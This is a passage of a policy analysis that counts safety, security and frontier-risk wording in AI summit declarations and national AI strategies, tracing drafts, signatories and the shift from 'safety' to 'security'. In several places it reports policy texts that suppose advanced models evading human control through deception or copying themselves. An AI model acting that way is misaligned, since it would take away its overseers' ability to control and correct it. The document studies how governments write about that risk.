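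"Trust" did not become the dominant term either. Words such as "trust", "trusted" and "trustworthy" occur three times in the Bletchley text, six times in the Ministerial Statement, and four times each in the Paris and New Delhi texts. The last two texts are shorter, so the rate rose from 2.6 per 1,000 words at Bletchley to 4.5 in New Delhi, a difference of about two words in a text as long as New Delhi's.

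The change from "safe" to "secure" can be dated roughly. The working group that prepared the subject was called "Safe and Trusted AI" and kept that name throughout. CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025) announces an official event under the same name on 11 December 2025. The declaration's heading for the subject is "Secure and Trusted AI", and the revised draft from the Council of the EU did not contain "safe" on 10 February 2026. The published documents don't show whether negotiators removed the word in those two months or the first draft never contained it.

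The word "safety" may also have been replaced in the name of the repository. Singh and colleagues call it the "AI Safety Commons" in their account of the working group's proposal, while the declaration uses "Trusted AI Commons". The first name may have been the group's working title, or Singh and colleagues may have been paraphrasing.

The word "security" can cover the same dangers that ministers discussed at Seoul. Singh and colleagues note that the renamed British and American institutes now test models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats, so a government that writes "security" could have biological weapons in mind. The New Delhi text uses the word twice, but neither use counts as frontier-risk language. "Security in AI systems" most naturally means protecting the systems from attackers, and "potential security aspects" is too vague to show whether governments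 still worry about weapons.

### Which findings depend on the word list

The same four texts give different trends under different lists. The figures are rates per 1,000 words.

| Word list | Bletchley | Seoul ministers | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe", "safety" and "risk" | 29.1 | 26.5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| The same, with "secure" and "security" | 29.1 | 31.6 | 11.3 | 3.4 |
| Catastrophic harm, loss of control and testing, narrow list | 7.0 | 5.6 | 0 | 0 |
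| The same, with "severe" and "thresholds" | 7.0 | 11.3 | 0 | 0 |

Counts on every list fall steeply between Seoul and Paris, by about two thirds on the two general lists and to zero on the two specific lists. Removing the names of summits and institutes would not change this. Using the Seoul leaders' declaration together with its annex would not change it either, although those texts contain testing terms but no specific danger. Counting "audit" in Paris and "benchmarks" in New Delhi would give each text a single doubtful match, which would also leave the result unchanged.

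The summit declarations stopped naming specific dangers in Paris, a year before the New Delhi summit that attracted most of the comment. That makes Paris the turning point for frontier-risk language. The New Delhi text does not contain the words "safety" or "risk", and their absence has become the standard example of the retreat, but it is a later change in general vocabulary.

Frontier-risk language fell by a fifth between Bletchley and Seoul if the list excludes "severe" and "thresholds", and rose by 60 per cent if it includes them. The broader list seems right here, given the examples that ministers attached to "severe risks". Even the narrow list has ten matches in the Ministerial Statement, compared with eight at Bletchley, so neither count gives much support to the claim that governments began to drop the subject at Seoul.

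The claim that governments replaced safety with security also depends on which texts researchers compare. Between the Bletchley and New Delhi texts alone, safety words fall from 15 to none and security words rise from none to three, which makes the claim look convincing. Adding the Seoul texts removes most of the effect.

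## Why a joint text cannot show which country changed

Eighteen countries and the European Union signed the main text at all four summits. In Seoul, the text they signed described models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The text they signed in New Delhi, 21 months later, named no dangers. This doesn't show that any of these governments changed its mind, because a joint text can drop a subject even when every government's views stay the same. The other signatories may have been different, a different host may have written the first draft, or the host may have wanted the signature of a government that would accept less than the others.

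### Who signed

Along with the EU, 28 countries backed the main text at Bletchley and 27, not including China, backed the one at Seoul. Mistakes occur even with the shortest list of countries, the one for the Seoul leaders' declaration. Singh and colleagues count nine countries in one column of their table and name ten in the next.

The country list attached to the Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is numbered to 58 but includes Estonia twice, so it contains 57 countries. Fifteen organisations follow, including the United Nations and the AI company Hugging Face. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a total of 61 countries and regional blocs. *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025) gives 58 countries plus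 the EU and the African Union.

The number of countries and organisations backing the New Delhi Declaration rose after the summit. On 21 February 2026, India's electronics minister announced 86 countries and two organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Three days later, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs also includes Colombia, bringing the total to 90 countries and two organisations, the EU and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development. Singh and colleagues report 92 countries plus those two organisations, so they probably counted the organisations twice.

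The next table covers the countries that signed most often. Its Bletchley and Seoul columns follow the lists that the UK government published with those texts.

| Signatories | Bletchley | Seoul leaders | Seoul ministers | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Netherlands, Rwanda, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
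| Britain, United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Brazil, China, Ireland | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A government that signs a joint text accepts the whole of it on that day, but it may not have wanted any particular sentence or noticed that one was missing. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) presented the Paris statement as building on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, although the Paris statement left out the specific dangers named in those texts.

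A missing signature can be even weaker evidence of a country's position. Only a small group of leaders took part in the Seoul leaders' session, and Britain capped the Bletchley summit at 100 people from 30 countries, as CSIS notes. Most countries therefore had no chance to sign at Bletchley. Of the 90 countries on the New Delhi list, 64 had not backed the Bletchley Declaration and 40 had not signed in Paris.

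China had accepted the phrase "catastrophic harm" at Bletchley, which helps rule out the explanation that China was the obstacle to detailed language on dangerous models. Someone might otherwise suspect this because China was absent from the Seoul text with the most detail on such models and came back for Paris, where the detail disappeared.

Larger groups also find it harder to agree on a contested passage. Suppose each government has a 2 per cent chance of refusing to sign because of a certain sentence, independently of the others, and the host deletes any sentence that would make a government refuse. With n countries, the sentence has a 0.98^n chance of surviving, which is 82 per cent for ten countries, 57 per cent for 28, 32 per cent for 57 and 16 per cent for 90, even though the governments in the largest group are no less worried than those in the smallest.

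Real summits don't follow this model closely. It predicts that the ten countries in the Seoul leaders' session would produce the most specific text, but the ministers of 27 countries did. A host can also keep wording that a country objects to and go without that country's signature, as France did in Paris.

### Who wrote the draft

The two summits with frontier-risk language in their main texts are the two that Britain helped to run. India helped lead the other two, as co-chair in Paris and host in New Delhi. With only four summits, a word count cannot separate the effect of the host from the effect of time.

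The hosts' influence on the drafting is easy to see. The New Delhi Declaration has two Sanskrit mottoes and is organised around seven "chakras". In a note that the Council of the European Union circulated in November 2024, France called AI's rapid progress a "paradigm shift", and the phrase appeared in the opening paragraph of the Paris statement three months later. In a July 2026 update to their study of the summits, Velasco and colleagues list host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat among the weaknesses that limit the summits' influence on policy.

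Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the Paris summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". France had signed the Bletchley Declaration 15 months before the summit. The French government may have changed its mind in between, but it seems at least as likely that it never shared Britain's concern and, as a guest, accepted a sentence it would not have written itself. In late 2023, France was already arguing against binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU.

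India's position is harder to interpret. In Paris its prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for common governance and standards that would "address risks", according to The Wire. The declaration from Modi's own summit contains neither "governance" nor "risk". Yet at the Paris summit S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's electronics ministry, told reporters that regulation was secondary to innovation for now. Singh and colleagues write that India did not push for "safety" in the declaration, but cite the repository of testing tools as evidence that India still cared about safety.

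The next summit should help to separate the effect of the host from the effect of time. Switzerland will host it in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the one after, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). If frontier-risk language returns in Geneva with mostly the same signatories, the case that the host explains the change will be much stronger.

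### Why London and Washington refused in Paris

The British government complained that the Paris text did too little. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Vallance (2025) said that Britain agreed with much of the text, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not go far enough on national security. A letter from another minister five months later, Twycross (2025), repeats this almost word for word and adds that Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) reported that, on the day Britain declined to sign, Downing Street said the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security" and denied a link with the American decision.

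Washington did not immediately explain its refusal, according to Reuters. The Wire relays a Financial Times report in which an unnamed official said the United States disagreed with the phrasing on international collaboration and multilateralism. CSIS says the American side reportedly disliked the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Both accounts are second-hand, but Vice President JD Vance publicly told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025).

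Counting both refusals as votes against AI safety would therefore misinterpret at least the British one. Frontier-risk language is also very unlikely to be why the United States refused, since the Paris text had almost none.

A year later both governments signed in New Delhi. Most of the vocabulary that Washington reportedly disliked had gone, along with "safe" and "safety":

| Words, excluding titles | Paris | New Delhi |
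|---|---|---|
| Governance | 5 | 0 |
| Sustainable | 5 | 0 |
| Inclusive | 4 | 0 |
| Human rights | 3 | 0 |
| Diversity | 2 | 0 |
| Multilateral | 1 | 0 |
| International cooperation | 2 | 2 |
| National sovereignty | 0 | 1 |

This pattern fits a text that India wrote, or cut, so that the United States could sign it. The day before India released the declaration, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also criticised the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance for its "atmosphere of fear". The Paris signatories had reaffirmed their commitment to start that dialogue, but the New Delhi text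 leaves it out.

The EU signed the same declaration as the US but described it in nearly opposite terms. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) connects the endorsement with "strengthening global AI governance". Both could sign because the declaration leaves governance out. Anyone who inferred a government's position from its signature would have to attribute the same view to both.

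Kratsios welcomed the move from "safety" to "action" and "impact" in the summits' names, but said it was not clear to him that the changes were much more than cosmetic.

Someone probably pressed India on the wording. DGA Group, a consultancy, writes that certain provisions "appear to have been softened under external pressure". It notes that the declaration omits "inclusivity", a central theme of Modi's speech, and that the proposed "AI Safety Commons" became the "Trusted AI Commons" during negotiations. A host doesn't usually drop a theme its own leader has stressed without a reason. But DGA Group names no government and gives no source for the renaming. The EU also had objections, and reportedly withheld support for some of the summit's projects because it thought they duplicated UN work.

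In an AFP report carried by Free Malaysia Today (2026), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute took the wide endorsement, especially the American signature, as proof that the AI industry approved of the agenda. The signature suggests that the declaration requires little of anyone. It is weaker evidence about whose wishes shaped the declaration, because the United States would accept such an undemanding text whoever wrote it.

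Britain's signature in New Delhi is hard to reconcile with its reasons for refusing in Paris. The New Delhi text has nothing on national security beyond a vague reference to "potential security aspects". One possible explanation is that the text has no governance passage, so it could not be unclear about governance. Another is that Britain prefers to stay close to the United States. Both countries refused in Paris and signed in New Delhi. Before the Paris summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that if signing was not in the new American administration's interests, Britain should strongly consider declining too. The British government's denial of this motive may still be true, and two joint decisions are too few to test it.

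The reluctant-signatory explanation is harder to apply to Paris because the United States didn't sign, so the final text did not have to stay within its limits. The French could still have cut passages in the hope that it would sign. The drafts are partial evidence on this, since the answer depends on when the passages were cut.

### What the drafts show

| Date | Version of the Paris text | Relevant wording |
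|---|---|---|
| By 13 December 2024 | Draft seen by MLex | A new global forum on AI governance, with contributions from the network of AI safety institutes |
| 30 January 2025 | Leaked draft | No forum and no institutes; the paragraph on safety is the same as in the final text |
| 7 February 2025 | Version sent to EU delegations | Same paragraph on safety; a different sentence on governance |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Adopted statement | The January sentence on governance is back |

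The December draft comes from *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit* (Hersey, 2024). The reference to the safety institutes was dropped in the roughly seven weeks between that draft and the leaked one. President Trump took office in that period, on 20 January. According to the Council of the European Union, the European Commission also showed drafts to EU member states on 14, 21 and 31 January and invited written comments. The version submitted on 4 February included revisions made in response. The reference could have been removed because of the United States, an EU member state or the French drafters themselves.

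The drafts also became less ambitious on other subjects. Hersey (2025), in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, reported on 4 February that the latest documents had scaled back goals on human rights, job protection, the environment and global governance. That makes a campaign aimed specifically at safety less likely. The published accounts of the early drafts also mention no passage on weapons or loss of control, so there is no evidence that anybody removed one, and the French may never have written one.

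Relying on a single draft can mislead, as the sentence on governance shows. In the 7 February version of the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), governments have "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the adopted statement, they instead take note of discussions in other international forums. A researcher with only those two texts would conclude that negotiators wrote the new sentence in the final days, but it was already in the leaked draft on 30 January.

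Votes inside the EU show little about governments' views on individual sentences. In its *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Council of the EU asked each delegation to answer yes or no to the whole text, and it recorded on 7 February that all had voted in favour. Delegations could attach their own statements, and those would be a much better place to look for differences between governments.

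The New Delhi drafts rule out late changes other than small language corrections. The final declaration otherwise matches both the revised draft that the Council of the EU circulated on 10 February 2026 and the text it put forward for endorsement three days later. The drafts had a blank for the number of countries, but the final text gives no number and refers simply to "participants from countries and international organizations".

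India delayed the release by a day to collect more signatures, according to *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI*, an AFP report in the Oman Observer. The wording had been settled since at least 10 February, so the extra day added signatures without any concessions on the text. If negotiators did remove "safety" and "inclusivity", they did so earlier. The February draft is labelled "revised", so at least one older version exists, but it does not seem to be public.

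Even a complete set of drafts would show only when a sentence disappeared, not who asked for the change. Finding that out requires the comments that governments sent in. At least one set exists for the Paris statement. The Austrian parliament's register of Council of the European Union papers lists "Comments from Austria" on it, dated 31 January 2025. Similar comments from other EU members could show which of them asked for changes, but not what the US, UK or Chinese governments told the French hosts directly.

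## National documents in the United States, Britain, Europe, Canada and Australia

The United States signed a declaration in New Delhi that does not name any danger from AI. Seven months earlier, its AI Action Plan had warned that the most powerful models might help people develop chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

The verdict for each concept on the word list is "dropped" if the concept appears in the earlier document but not the later one, "reworded" if the later document expresses it in different terms, "held" if the later document mentions it about as much, "rose" if the later document mentions it more, and "never present" if neither document mentions it. The American verdicts are based on word counts. The others are provisional because they are based on particular passages, which can show that a government raised a subject but not that it left one out.

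### United States

The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is an executive order that instructs federal agencies. President Biden signed it two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), from the Trump administration, lists recommended actions. Both documents begin with a statement of aims, and those openings are the fairest parts to compare.

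Two shorter texts have followed. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from March, makes recommendations to Congress. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), from 2 June, is an executive order, so it is the closest in type to Biden's order.

| | 2023 order, purpose and policy | 2025 plan, introduction | 2025 plan, whole | March 2026 recommendations | June 2026 order |
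|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate length in words | 1,500 | 640 | 7,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Safe, safely, safety | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk, risks | 15 | 1 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Frontier | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Catastrophic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These counts exclude headings and footnotes. The counts for the body of the plan are based on the plain text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

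The general word "safety" has almost disappeared. The plan's introduction is too short to be conclusive evidence of this. All seven safety words in the two openings are in the longer one, which would happen by chance about 8 per cent of the time if both used such words equally often. But the other 6,000 or so words of the plan include "safety" only once, in "safety-critical", and the two texts from 2026 don't include it at all.

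The tone of the openings differs as much as the counts. Biden wrote that AI holds "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". In their introduction, Trump's advisers use "dangerous" only to describe the Biden administration's policy on AI, though they promise in one sentence to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI".

The plan's 15 uses of "risk" have little in common. Five are in a section on frontier models. Others appear in passages on deepfakes, the theft of American technology and businesses' slow adoption of AI, which the plan attributes partly to a lack of clear standards for reducing risk. One is in the title of the AI Risk Management Framework, which the administration wants its standards agency to revise to remove "references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

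The administration listed the subjects it wanted deleted, an instruction governments rarely publish. Catastrophic harm, loss of control and safety testing are not on the list.

#### Weapons, control and testing

The results for the specific lists differ from those for the general words. The next table covers the 2023 order up to its rules for testing models (section 4.2) and the three later texts in full.

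| Subject | 2023 order | 2025 plan | March 2026 recommendations | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Help for non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | The same four kinds, plus explosives; also "harmful pathogens" | None | None |
| Cyberattacks | Automated discovery and use of software flaws | Attacks named as a risk from powerful models | Only scams and fraud | The main subject |
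| Loss of control | Models that evade human control or copy themselves | Research on "AI control systems" | None | None |
| Testing | Companies must report the results of red-teaming | Government evaluates models together with developers | Agencies able to "understand" model capabilities | Classified benchmarks and voluntary early access |

Biden's order defines a "dual-use foundation model" by its size, its range of uses and its ability to do serious harm. It does not use the term "frontier AI" in these sections. The order gives three examples of serious harm: a model might make it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or allow the "evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation.

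The word list searches for "evad*" near "oversight", which matches "evade" but not "evasion". The passage still counts because "control" and "deception" both match when the subject is an advanced model. A search using only the strict part of the list would miss the clearest American sentence on loss of control.

The wording on weapons stayed the same from 2023 to 2025. The plan has a section of about 250 words on the need to evaluate national security risks in frontier models, which begins, "The most powerful AI systems may pose novel national security risks". Its examples are cyberattacks and the weapons listed in the table. The section is more specific than anything in the Paris or New Delhi declarations, and about as specific as the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

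The next section of the plan, on biosecurity, adds about 175 words. In it, the administration warns that AI could give malicious people new ways to make harmful pathogens. No term on the catastrophic-risk list matches this warning, so a reader has to add it manually. The proposed remedy is stricter than most of the plan. It would require federally funded research institutions to use DNA suppliers that screen their orders and customers, with enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

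In the 2023 order, the danger comes from non-experts, "non-state actors" and the model itself, whereas in the plan it comes mainly from malicious people and foreign adversaries. American models matter in the plan partly because their risks are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. Scoring the two documents against a list of dangerous capabilities would give them almost the same result on weapons and miss this difference.

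The treatment of loss of control changed more. The administration concedes in the plan that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", which makes their behaviour hard to predict. At Bletchley, governments gave much the same reason for concern and went on to raise "issues of control" and catastrophic harm. The administration instead says that this unpredictability will make it harder for the armed forces to use advanced AI where lives are at stake.

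The proposed remedy is research on interpretability (how a model arrives at its outputs), control and robustness. "Control" probably includes methods for keeping a model within limits that people set, so two uses of the word meet the conditional rule. No sentence describes a model that evades oversight or copies itself. The fairest verdict is "reworded", because the warning is gone but a research programme remains.

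The vocabulary of testing also changed. "Red-team" and "red-teaming" occur seven times in the 2023 order up to section 4.2 but nowhere in the three later texts. A researcher who counted only those terms would mistake this change in wording for a loss of US government interest in testing models.

The plan uses words beginning with "evaluat" 19 times, but only six of these are in the sections on frontier models and biosecurity. Two of the six come from one sentence that appears word for word in both sections. The other 13 are about state regulations, the labour market, military workflows and the general science of measuring AI.

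One of the false matches is the plan's call for "evaluations of frontier models from the People's Republic of China for alignment" with Communist Party talking points. This is a test for censorship, so it counts as neither testing for dangerous capabilities nor loss of control. A careless reader, and quite possibly a language model, would mistake it for safety testing because it contains "evaluations of frontier models" from one list and "alignment" from another.

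The verbs also became weaker. Under the 2023 order, the Commerce Department was to *require* companies to report their red-team results, including any on biological weapons and "self-replication or propagation". Under the plan, the government instead evaluates models "in partnership with frontier AI developers".

#### The 2026 texts

The March 2026 recommendations have one sentence on frontier models. It says that Congress should make sure national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand what these models can do, along with "any associated national security considerations", and have plans to "mitigate potential concerns". The sentence has 43 words, about 4 per cent of the text, and names no weapons. The plan's section on frontier models takes up about the same share of a much longer document but names five kinds of weapon, a difference that measuring only the share of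 text would miss.

In the recommendations, "considerations" and "concerns" have replaced "risks", much as governments wrote of "potential security aspects" in the New Delhi declaration a month earlier. The word "risks" appears only in reference to the sexual exploitation and self-harm of minors. The promised "testing environments" are another false match, since they are places for companies to build products.

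By June 2026, frontier risk had returned to White House policy in a narrower form. Trump ordered agencies to set up "a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

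This language is clearly about safety testing, although it contains neither "safety" nor "test". The matching terms are "benchmarking" and "threshold". "Risk" appears once, in "insider-risk", which refers to leaks by staff. A general count would score the order at almost zero, yet it describes a procedure for examining dangerous models before release. No summit declaration has described such a procedure in as much detail.

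The order is also much narrower than Biden's. It defines frontier models by cyber capability alone, so a model that could design a pathogen but not attack a computer network would fall outside the definition as written. Trump specified that the section should not be read as authorising a mandatory licence.

The rest of the American wording from 2026 is harder to count. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised the voluntary testing framework in August but did not release it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. No corpus can therefore include the document that probably contains the most language on testing, and tables should record it as missing rather than as a zero.

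A memo to national security agencies, also from June, uses "frontier" in another sense, referring to models as assets that need protection. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an instruction to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries. "Frontier" became more common in American documents as "safety" disappeared, but the word alone doesn't show concern about what a model might do.

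The plan puts CAISI in charge of most evaluations. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A search for "CAISI" will not find the new abbreviation.

A corpus of speeches would show an American government that rejects the subject of frontier risk, while the plan and the June order show one that stopped saying "safety" but kept writing about testing. Michael Kratsios dismissed "speculative risks" in New Delhi, yet he and two other officials signed the plan's introduction, which includes a promise to monitor "unforeseen risks". The two statements don't quite contradict each other, since Kratsios was attacking risk as a basis for global governance.

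### Britain

The British comparison is between two documents on regulation and one on growth. The earlier two are the March 2023 white paper on AI regulation and the government's February 2024 response to the consultation on it. The later one is the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government. That difference in purpose alone would produce some decline in risk language.

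The two earlier documents also differ from each other. In the white paper, ministers mentioned existential risk from artificial general intelligence as an example of an unlikely but very harmful risk for a central team to monitor. In the response, three months after Bletchley, they discussed highly capable general-purpose AI at length and sorted its risks into harms to society, misuse, and "autonomy", meaning systems that act outside human control. A researcher will therefore find a steeper fall in frontier-risk language when starting from the response than from the white paper.

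British documents from before ChatGPT suggest that the response was the exception. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), the National AI Strategy of 2021 dealt mainly with bias, lack of transparency and disruption to jobs, although a section at the end proposed future work on potentially catastrophic risks. In a policy paper of July 2022, ministers asked regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks associated with AI".

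Britain's documents went from a short passage in 2021 to a warning against hypothetical risks in 2022, a brief mention in early 2023, a full discussion in early 2024 and then a plan about opportunity. This looks more like a peak around Bletchley than a long commitment that Britain abandoned in 2025. It also supports the earlier caution about any series that starts in 2023.

In the 2025 plan, Clifford recommended continued support for the AI Safety Institute and its research on evaluating models, but safety was less prominent than before. In an introduction that Ritchie and colleagues quote, the technology minister, Peter Kyle, wrote that Britain should lead in "seizing the opportunities of AI, as we have done on AI safety". Kyle presented safety as an achievement and opportunity as the next task. A month later, participants in Paris also treated safety as a past achievement.

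#### Burnham's remarks of November 2026

The strongest recent British statement on loss of control comes from spoken remarks, not a strategy. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a House of Commons committee that countries should agree on the core principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

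Burnham also warned that control might be lost because AI could soon reach a point where it improves itself "without human direction". Self's *Burnham* (2026) reports the phrase "dangerous tipping point". This is called recursive self-improvement, when AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Xinhua's *Le PM britannique exhorte les nations à maintenir l'IA sous contrôle humain* (2026) reports that Burnham based the warning partly on recent conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI laboratories. Burnham asked companies to be open about their models and offered the institute's help with independent evaluation.

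The text clearly contains two of the three concepts, and "dangerous tipping point" comes close to the third. Yet the strict word list matches almost nothing, because it includes "loss of control" but not "retain control" and has no entry for recursive self-improvement. Only the conditional rule, which counts "control" when the passage is about advanced AI, captures the central sentence. Under the rules for building the list, a researcher should now add the missing term and recount every text.

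The French-language report from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, is also a small example of the translation problem. It translates "AI Security Institute" as "Institut pour la sécurité de l'IA", which could equally be a translation of the institute's old name, the AI Safety Institute.

Burnham's remarks can't replace the 2025 plan as Britain's later document. British prime ministers have used dramatic language about AI before. In 2019, Boris Johnson asked the United Nations General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", and Ritchie and colleagues note that no policy followed immediately. In 2021, his government's AI strategy covered extreme risks in one section at the end. Burnham's language is much more precise than Johnson's and came with a new Cabinet committee on AI, but it won't be clear whether it has entered British strategy until the next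 strategy is published.

### The European Union

The European Union's law and its strategies use different vocabularies. The AI Act of 2024 has rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a term that is not on the word list and that refers to banks in most official texts. In the Act, it means a risk that is specific to the most capable of these models and could spread widely and harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers of models with this risk must evaluate them, partly through adversarial testing, which is close to red-teaming.

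One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) is more explicit, referring to "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which combines two phrases from the Bletchley Declaration. Like the G7's code of conduct, the recital also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. Wording from voluntary international texts thus became part of a binding law, and it remains there regardless of what governments sign at later summits.

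The recital shows another limit of the word list. EU legislators mentioned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and, later in the same clause, the development of weapons. More than five words separate "nuclear" from "weapons", so the search finds no match.

The code of practice of July 2025, which independent experts wrote to help companies comply with the Act, lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers have to assess, along with weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also defines the term, which the Act mentions only in a phrase in a recital. The code came five months after the EU endorsed the Paris statement, which does not mention loss of control.

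The European Commission's 2025 strategies focus on developing and adopting AI rather than on frontier risk. The AI Continent Action Plan, from April, covers computing power, data, adoption, skills and simpler rules. The Apply AI Strategy, from October, encourages businesses and public bodies to think "AI first" when they have a problem to solve. It also announces a frontier AI initiative, which aims for Europe to build frontier models.

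The code came out between the two strategies, so the differences between these documents do not show that the EU changed its mind. A researcher could accurately report rising concern from the code or a programme for adoption from the Apply AI Strategy, depending on which they took as the EU's latest text.

The EU's older strategies did not dwell on catastrophe either. Ritchie and colleagues describe the 2018 strategy as combining economic benefits with data protection, digital rights and ethics, and quote that year's coordinated plan on safeguards for "fundamental rights and freedoms". The 2025 strategies should be compared with those documents, and if any risk received less attention by 2025, it was harm to people's rights.

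### France and Germany

Neither country has two documents that can be fairly compared. France set out stages of its national strategy in 2018, 2021 and early 2025, but none around the time of the Bletchley summit. An expert commission advising the government published a long report on AI policy in March 2024. Anne Bouverot, who later led the Paris summit, co-chaired the commission. Comparing that report with the 2025 strategy would repeat the error of comparing documents by different authors.

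Germany published its AI strategy in 2018 and updated it in 2020. Its research ministry published an action plan for AI research in November 2023, and in 2025 the government adopted a government-wide high-tech agenda that covers AI and other technologies, such as quantum computing and biotechnology.

Both governments backed one text from the relevant months, the joint paper of late 2023 in which they and Italy argued for self-regulation. The aim was for European developers to "emerge and carry our voice and values in the global race of AI", in the words Kraus quotes.

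The paper is a joint negotiating position, so it can't serve as the earlier document in a paired comparison. But it weakens the idea that European governments wrote cautiously in 2023 and competitively in 2025, because it already used the language of a race when concern was supposedly at its peak.

### Canada and Australia

Canada has no national strategy from 2023 or early 2024 to use as a baseline, so a later strategy could not show whether frontier-risk language had increased or decreased. The federal government launched its Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy in 2017 and a second phase in 2022, focusing mainly on commercial use, standards, and talent and research. The nearest text to Bletchley is a voluntary code of conduct for developers of generative AI, from September 2023. Safety is one of its principles, but it is a code for companies and so belongs in the same category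 as the G7's code.

The 2022 phase could serve as a substitute if the table gave its date. Because it predates ChatGPT, any later mention of frontier risk would probably look like a rise. A series that begins at Bletchley has the opposite bias, which is a good reason not to average the two kinds of pair together.

Australia comes closer to having a pair of documents. Its government published an interim response to a consultation on safe and responsible AI in January 2024 and a National AI Plan in December 2025. The response proposed rules on testing, transparency and accountability for AI in high-risk settings. The plan's goals are to capture the opportunities of AI, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. The plan also assigns a new AI Safety Institute to monitor and test new AI systems.

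Australia put safety among the main goals of its strategy ten months after the Paris summit, but this doesn't prove that it wrote about catastrophic risk or loss of control. "Keeping Australians safe" could mostly concern scams, deepfakes and harm to children, and the testing proposed in 2024 was more for high-risk uses, such as medical devices, than for frontier models. Koundouri and colleagues found a high rate of "risk" for Australia, but that rate covers every kind of risk.

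### Verdicts

| Government | Documents compared | Catastrophic risk | Loss of control | Safety testing | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Order of October 2023; AI Action Plan of July 2025 | Held, for weapons | Reworded as a research problem | Reworded, from "red-team" to "evaluate" | Counts |
| United States | Order of October 2023; order of June 2026 | Dropped | Dropped | Reworded, for cyber capabilities only | Counts |
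| Britain | White paper of 2023 and response of 2024; AI Opportunities Action Plan of 2025 | Probably dropped | Probably dropped | Held | Passages; purposes differ |
| Britain, speech only | Burnham's remarks of November 2026 | "Dangerous tipping point" | Explicit | Explicit | Not a strategy, so no verdict |
| EU, law | AI Act of 2024; code of practice of 2025 | Held | Rose | Held | Passages; a statute and a code |
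| EU, strategy | AI Continent Action Plan and Apply AI Strategy of 2025 | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | No early strategy of the same kind |
| France | None | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | No fair pair |
| Germany | None | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | No fair pair |
| Canada | None | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | No early document |
| Australia | Interim response of January 2024; National AI Plan of December 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Held, in a broad sense | Passages; kinds of document differ |

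## National documents in Asia and Africa

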